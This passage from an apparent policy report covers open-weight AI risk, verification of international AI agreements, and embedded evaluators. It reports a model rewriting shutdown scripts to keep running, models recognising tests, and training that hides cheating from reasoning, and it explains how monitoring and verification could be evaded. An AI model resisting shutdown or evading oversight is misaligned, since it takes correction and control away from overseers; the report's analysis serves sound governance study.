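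Publication therefore saves this developer 98% of the computation. It also lets the developer skip the stage that takes the most chips and time, which is the stage other countries would be most likely to notice. So an agreement that restricts RL but lets its members publish their strongest pretrained models would help anyone who wanted to break it.

How much an open-weight release saves an outsider depends on what is already public. Publishing another model no better than K2.5 would save them nothing, since K2.5 is already available.

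### The case for openness

In July 2026 Moonshot's new model Kimi K3 nearly matched leading American models, and some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that openness makes AI safer overall.

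The clearest benefit of open-weight release is to safety research. Some experiments, including part of AISI's own work, require access to a model's parameters. When Redwood's researchers repeated Anthropic's experiment on cheating, they used a model whose weights Meta had published. Outsiders can also check a company's claims about an open model without asking permission.

The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair, but the comparison is only partly right. Programmers can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can yet read billions of parameters that way. When researchers find a flaw in an open model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

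Openness also limits the power of a few companies. Businesses can run a published model on their own machines, keep their data private, and switch suppliers if prices rise. The signatories add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company could affect many people at once.

Open weights give countries without a frontier laboratory some independence. In June 2026 the US government temporarily allowed only American citizens to access two of Anthropic's most capable models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* observes that such restrictions make open models more attractive. The permanence of a release is its main danger, but it is also one of its main benefits, because a foreign hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or the developer decides.

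It is harder to say whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

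Whether to avoid open-weight release may depend on the field. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to produce and distribute. Defenders can repair software much faster, so the argument for giving them open models is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

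### Measuring what a release adds

Releasing a dangerous model may add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers call the added risk marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

OpenAI made such a comparison in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release added little in this respect.

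A more recent case is the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. Because more capable open models were already available when it was assessed, its marginal risk appears low.

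The comparison also depends on how the model behaves. Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia urges caution about this result because the model often recognized that it was being tested. Attackers who adapted their prompts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in the findings. Concordia tested the model through an API, sending it requests over the internet, so the results do not cover what someone could achieve by retraining the weights.

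A cheap model can also add risk without being the most capable. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

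The result also depends on the models chosen for comparison. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these averages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

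Kimi K3 adds a good deal to what the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, could do, but nothing to what the closed American models can do. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, while the evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. An attacker would therefore get less from the closed models than the table suggests, so the comparison with GLM-5.2 is the better guide to K3's marginal risk.

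Small increases in risk can also add up. If regulators approved every release that scored no more than ten points above the best open model, four releases could raise the best open score on the exploit test from 24% to 64%. Each release would look acceptable, but the total increase in risk might not be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this problem. A sensible rule would also compare each release with a fixed starting point.

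### Safeguards that survive retraining

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out from the start, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by using an automatic filter to remove text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data, then training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. It used harmless questions as a proxy to measure the models' dangerous knowledge.

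The filtered models knew much less about these subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models substantially resisted relearning the material when the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps.

This is a large improvement on refusal training, but the attack used little compute. It took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or a few hours on one H100 chip. A well-funded attacker with suitable data could train for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering offers less protection against people who already have the right documents.

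Filtering training data probably works best where the danger comes from specialized facts. Hacking relies on general programming skill, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model for ordinary software work. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training, though Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that the company had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Filtering also would not stop an outsider from using RL to train a published model on long tasks, so it does little to protect an agreement on training routes.

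Other methods are in development. In July 2026 Amodei pointed to research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer. Amodei wants each model tested to see whether such methods reduce the risk enough.

### The gap between open and closed models

Most of the leading open models now come from China. Estimates of how far they trail closed models vary with the test and the date, as figures from CAISI (2026), AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show:

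| Evaluator and date | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened. But public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Six months, give or take a few, is a reasonable estimate of the lag for late 2026.

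Banning only American companies from releasing open weights would therefore achieve little. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on an index of general capability, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An attacker who could not download an American model would choose a better Chinese one. Foreign governments and businesses would do the same and become more dependent on China.

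Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse any better because, as Amodei argues, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to attack others.

The lag also matters for an agreement among American companies to avoid a training route. If they stopped at today's level and Chinese developers continued at their present speed, anyone could download equally capable models in about six months. The delay might be longer. Amodei says Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so American companies could not count on a longer delay.

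### Current rules on open weights

American rules concentrate on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some of them for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far seem to cover open ones. A January 2025 export rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models and exempted published weights, but the Commerce Department abandoned it that May. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Amodei prefers to control the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

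The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and summarize their training data. The exemption does not apply to open models that pose systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties as providers of closed models.

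Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, people who retrain a published model generally also become its legal provider if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The forbidden RL in the earlier example used less than 2% of the compute behind Kimi K2.5, so it would fall far below that threshold.

Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance AI development and security. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and openness, which some observers took as approval of open-weight releases whatever the risk. Webster notes that Xi also called in that speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis.

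### Options between a ban and no rule

DeepSeek adopted a capability threshold on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers in each area of risk:

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
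| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety |

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the guardrails of its hosted service, since people who download the model would not have them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) explains that for L2 models, DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that remain effective after release and considers releasing the model in stages. The policy requires an estimate of each release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which addresses the problem of small increases adding up.

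The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model that would be L3 in December 2026 could be L1 a year later without becoming any safer. The approving committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, with outside experts added only when necessary. 程 asks how the company will quantify the margin of safety. An outside evaluator and some fixed limits would make the policy much stronger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends third-party audits and continuous monitoring for any open release that exceeds the closed frontier.

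Developers can also delay publishing the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A delay keeps all the benefits of openness and has few drawbacks, but it helps only if people use the time to fix something. After GLM-5.3 came out, Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Two weeks may be enough to find such weaknesses, but many organizations take longer to repair them. A developer could end the delay once certain conditions are met, such as particular fixes reaching users, instead of choosing a date in advance.

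Staged access makes the wait more useful. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release as a general alternative to fully open or fully closed models. A developer might first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and finally publish them only if no serious problem appeared. It could still withdraw the model completely during the first stage.

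In the second stage, someone might leak the weights. If 50 institutions held copies and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39%. Researchers could do much of their work without downloading the weights if the developer let them run experiments on them inside its own data center. That would protect the weights better, but it would not give other countries independence, because the developer could still cut them off.

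Members of an agreement on training routes could combine these options by freely publishing models no stronger than the best ones already public, and testing stronger models in stages before deciding whether to release them. The tests would have to include further training by the forbidden route, on a small scale and under tight security, because a model that is harmless when published might become dangerous after only a day of RL by someone else.

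## Whether an agreement to avoid a route could be checked

Companies and governments that agree to avoid a training route will want to know whether the others are avoiding it too. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Some routes would be easier to check than others. Anyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but an AI agent that chooses its own experiments may leave no trace outside the company's logs.

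### The chips behind a large training run

Large pretraining runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips for so long. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 10^21 in 29 days. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take 1,000 chips 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips just as long.

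An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 115,000 American homes, and inspectors could look for its grid connection and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a large hospital. A developer willing to wait nine and a half months could reach 10^24 FLOP with only 100 chips.

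Finding a data center does not reveal what its owner uses it for. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that useful and harmful models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because inspectors would struggle to detect secret data centers.

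### Registers, snapshots and random inspections

Much of the later work on verification builds on Shavit's proposal, which starts with a register of chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip from owner to owner. The register would have to be almost complete. If the world had ten million AI chips and the register covered 99% of them, the 100,000 unregistered chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

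A large part of checking an agreement is finding the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies search for them using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and tips from insiders. They think voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each suspect the other of leaving some chips unregistered.

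Shavit also proposes that each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, copy the model weights from the chip's memory at random moments. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would get only a hash, a short code computed from it. Any change to the copy would change the hash, so inspectors could later confirm that the owner had produced an unaltered copy without having held the weights.

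The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching record. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the record, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. If a developer had falsified 100 of a record's 1,000 segments, inspectors who repeated 30 at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. They would have to tolerate small differences, because even honest training does not repeat exactly, and a cheat could try to exploit that tolerance.

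Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for a month of forbidden training, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Each chip in the forbidden run has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot that month, so a chip picked at random from the company's 100,000 has a 0.95% chance of having saved a snapshot from that run. Inspectors would have to examine about 240 chips for a 90% chance of catching the company. If the company had used all 100,000 chips for the run, examining one would probably be enough.

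Snapshots taken before a run passes its limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The method therefore reliably detects only runs that reach about twice the limit, unless inspectors use a lower threshold.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could catch training runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. At MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Shavit's calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors, an agency that governments could afford, though more would be needed if the world had more chips.

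The records would also show how a developer had trained a model. Shavit says inspectors could determine what fraction of the training steps used RL, for example, and could check rules that combine the amount of RL with the model's scores on particular tests. In principle, inspectors could check a rule about methods for any large run on registered chips. But the system does not cover small runs or the retraining of existing models on a few chips, and Shavit had no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Some chips would need exemptions for such work, and cheats could try to exploit those exemptions.

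### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer used its declared computing power as it said, and they must establish that it has no undeclared computing power, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. A cheat will choose whichever task the inspectors do worst. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both tasks:

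| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run | A supplier or government may have tampered with them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
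| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages expose violations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the evidence |

Measurement error is a serious problem at large sites. If power meters at a site with 100,000 chips are accurate only to within 2%, they cannot rule out secret work on 2,000 chips, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about two weeks.

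Several imperfect layers of verification can still be effective together. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time, and the three that depend on people would miss it 12.5% of the time. In practice those three could easily fail together, because a small, loyal team would have few informers, give few inconsistent answers in interviews and leave little for spies to intercept.

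Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They judged in 2025 that the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress. They also warned that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power, so several parties should, for example, have to approve any use of monitoring devices to shut chips down.

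### Routes that leave fewer traces

From outside, RL looks much like ordinary use of a model, because a large part of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which takes the same operations as answering customers. If a developer generates ten attempts at each task and trains the model only on the best one, generation accounts for about 77% of the arithmetic. The attempts do not depend on one another, so the developer can generate them on chips in many buildings.

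RL can also be done with little computing power. It would take 100 chips 29 days to perform the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training. Sixteen chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored in one place, would take about six months, or three months with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors could not tell from the finished model whether it became good at long projects through forbidden RL or by imitating human work. To check a rule against rewarding only the final result, they would need the tasks, the scoring code and a sample of the model's attempts.

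The checks on unreadable reasoning depend on how the developer made it unreadable. If the model's design lets it run the same layers repeatedly, inspectors can see this in its code and count the steps it can take before writing a token. They could do this long after training, because the design remains part of the model. A penalty on what the model writes is much harder to find. It may be a single line in the scoring code and leave no clear mark on the weights. A developer can even apply one by accident, as Google did. Inspectors could test saved versions of the model to see whether it had become less likely to mention its cheating, but only if the developer had kept those versions.

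AI-run research is probably the hardest route to observe. Agents write programs and run experiments, many of them short, and human researchers could have launched the same jobs. A network tap might show which program ran, but not whether a human or an agent had the idea for it. The useful evidence is in the agents' logs, approval records, and the memories of staff.

Staff impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a company's research. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Logs can provide better evidence. If someone approved 400 experiments in an eight-hour day, they spent an average of at most 72 seconds on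 each, which suggests that the agents were making the decisions. A company that expected this check could divide the approvals among more people, but more people would then know what it was doing.

Open-weight release is the easiest route to check, because a release has little effect unless people can find it. Secretly giving the weights to an ally would be harder to detect, and so would what people did with a model after it was published.

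### Checking a ban on research

The MIRI draft would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. The research would be harder to detect because people can develop new ideas without a data center. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits. If a run used a technique not on the approved list, this would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

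These checks work best when a project needs many people. If everyone who knew about a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. AI agents could let 20 people do work that once took hundreds, so automating research weakens the checks that are closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that highly capable AI might also help a cheat defeat the verification technology itself.

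The research ban matters for the training limits too. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the number of chips needed to reproduce one that now takes 10^26 FLOP will fall quickly, even if the chips themselves do not improve:

| Years from now | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 140 |
| 8 | 15 |

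After eight years, the run would fit on a cluster too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft. At the 60-fold yearly rate that MIRI's team has raised as a possibility, this would take a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress.

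Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the ceiling on computation, but each threefold reduction would roughly triple the number of chips inspectors had to sample. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. So although the ceiling is easy to check, it will last only if the research ban slows the improvement of algorithms, and compliance with that ban is hard to check.

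### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside a company can see much of what chip logs and satellite images would not show. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies to report incidents and check whether safety commitments are being kept, and Anthropic has already agreed to admit them. He calls their access the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and cites the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

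*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors work for public authorities and have legal powers to demand records, while AI evaluators work for private organizations and see what the companies have agreed to show them.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have signed an open letter about the terms such evaluators need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, sets five conditions:

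- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies can remove information only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
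- Evaluators have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff.

METR's work at Anthropic met some of these conditions. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, RL and the computing power used for each, along with forecasts for a future model. An evaluator would need much of the same information to check whether a company had avoided a route. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

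METR could also say which of its conclusions depended on the evidence Anthropic had redacted. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report. In the company's letter to the committee, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Secrecy may hinder checking an agreement less than it hinders estimating how fast research is going. A rival needs to know only whether a company broke a rule, and an evaluator can report that without revealing how the company trains its models. But the rival must trust the evaluator. OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept the word of METR, an American nonprofit, about either company.

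OpenAI has taken some steps toward having the training itself checked. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest RL run so far, using saved versions of the model, samples of its attempts and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them.

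Altman had promised outsiders access like an employee's, but OpenAI's pilot with Apollo appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

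Even with complete access to one RL run, evaluators could not tell whether the company had done forbidden training elsewhere. They would also need a full list of the jobs run on all the company's chips. Chip monitoring can show that no large job is missing from that list, and embedded evaluators can find out what the listed jobs were for, so checking an agreement would require both.

Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. None of this shows that a particular assessment was biased, but regulators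 could remove much of the pressure to be lenient by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and guaranteeing their access by law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have now agreed to a more conventional kind of check. Under commitments that the White House published on 3 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. But the commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also contain no common rule about training routes for the auditors to check.

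### Are the most feared routes the hardest to check?

Nobody has measured the routes' relative danger, so a ranking by how easy they are to check can only be compared with people's fears and the uneven evidence behind them. The table starts with the easiest route to check.

| Route | Check from outside | Check from inside the company | Concern about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Easy | Easy | Depends on what is already public |
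| Larger pretraining | Good for the largest runs, once inspectors can track chips | Easy | Worries Pachocki; Kaplan suspects RL is worse |
| Outcome-rewarded RL on long tasks | Poor, except for very large runs on monitored chips | Good, with access to tasks, scoring code and attempts | Strong evidence against flawed environments, less against the method |
| Unreadable reasoning | Very poor | Good for the model's design, harder for penalties | Strong evidence against penalties on reasoning |
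| Recursive self-improvement | Very poor | Partial | The first priority for Türk and Brakel; little direct evidence of harm so far |

The routes that cause the most concern are mostly the hardest for an outsider to check. Recursive self-improvement, which many people would limit first, is at the bottom of the table, and the two routes just above it are the ones most closely linked to deception and loss of oversight. The main exception is larger pretraining, which worries both Pachocki and MIRI but is fairly easy to check.

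The training routes people fear can be hard to check, partly because the same features cause both problems. People fear self-improvement because few humans may be left in the process to notice a mistake, which would also leave few to report a violation. Unreadable reasoning worries people because it hides what a model is doing, including from inspectors.

A cap on pretraining alone would be the simplest agreement to verify, so negotiators might prefer it. But it could push companies toward RL and AI-run research, where violations of any later agreement would be harder to find. An agreement among companies that admit evaluators could cover those routes from the beginning. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to start with chips and large training runs, unless each country let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

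Verification only has to catch violations that would bring a large advantage, and catch them soon enough for others to respond. If forbidden AI-run research doubled a company's rate of progress, a three-month violation would put it three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Rivals might tolerate that risk, but not if research were accelerating so fast that three months produced a decisive lead. Checks on self-improvement would therefore need to become more frequent as AI took over more of the work.

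### What is ready and what has to be built

Governments could set up confidential whistleblower programs and start interviewing staff now. Their intelligence agencies already collect information about foreign technology. Companies could also require their AI agents to keep complete logs and let evaluators read them, without new hardware. These measures would make secret violations riskier, especially for large companies with many employees, but would not give a rival state much confidence that the agreement was being kept.

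Auditing is less mature. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to help establish auditing standards for frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported its launch only in January. The auditors that the six companies hire in December will start work before the field has a settled method.

The hardware needs the most work. Baker and colleagues list missing pieces, including chip designs that both sides can examine, network taps that can confirm what a cluster ran, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for fake training records. Both sides would also need small, jointly guarded computing clusters to repeat parts of a declared run. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary trials with companies, and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices. Governments could begin both before agreeing on any limit. If they wait, inspectors may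 later have to find, refit or replace every chip that manufacturers sell without these features.

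## Whether companies and governments would agree

Being able to check an agreement helps only if companies or governments are willing to make one. Scientists have occasionally agreed to avoid a line of research. In the best-known case, biologists in the 1970s sorted genetic engineering experiments by risk and banned only a few.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

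In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh the risks first. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories seem to have respected it.

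In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace the pause. They let most experiments resume and matched each kind to a level of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice for the least risky to sealed rooms with airlocks for the most risky. Scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

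The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment and three levels of weakened host. They also banned six kinds of experiment, including work with the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum and the release of modified organisms into the environment. NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the rules, but it had no power over companies that did not take its money.

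NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumors in mice into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the mice almost never became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times starting that year, and in the early 1980s it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review.

Commercial interest was growing by then. In 1978 the company Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, which exempted them from the strictest rules. A rival Harvard team working with copied DNA had to fly to a high-containment laboratory at a British military site. Genentech's method caused no harm, but it is an early example of developers getting around a rule about methods by reaching the same result another way.

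### Mirror life and the Soviet weapons program

In December 2024, "Confronting risks of mirror life", an article in *Science* by 38 scientists, called for restraint before anyone could create mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread among people, animals and plants.

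The scientists thought that nobody could make a mirror cell for at least ten years. They recommended that researchers not try and that funders not pay for attempts. Some of these scientists had been working toward mirror cells themselves. The proposed restriction has an unusually clear boundary because it covers mirror cells but not individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

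The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government can sign an agreement and secretly break it. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then expanded its secret weapons program. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, many of them for Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

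The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. Ken Alibek, a leader of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

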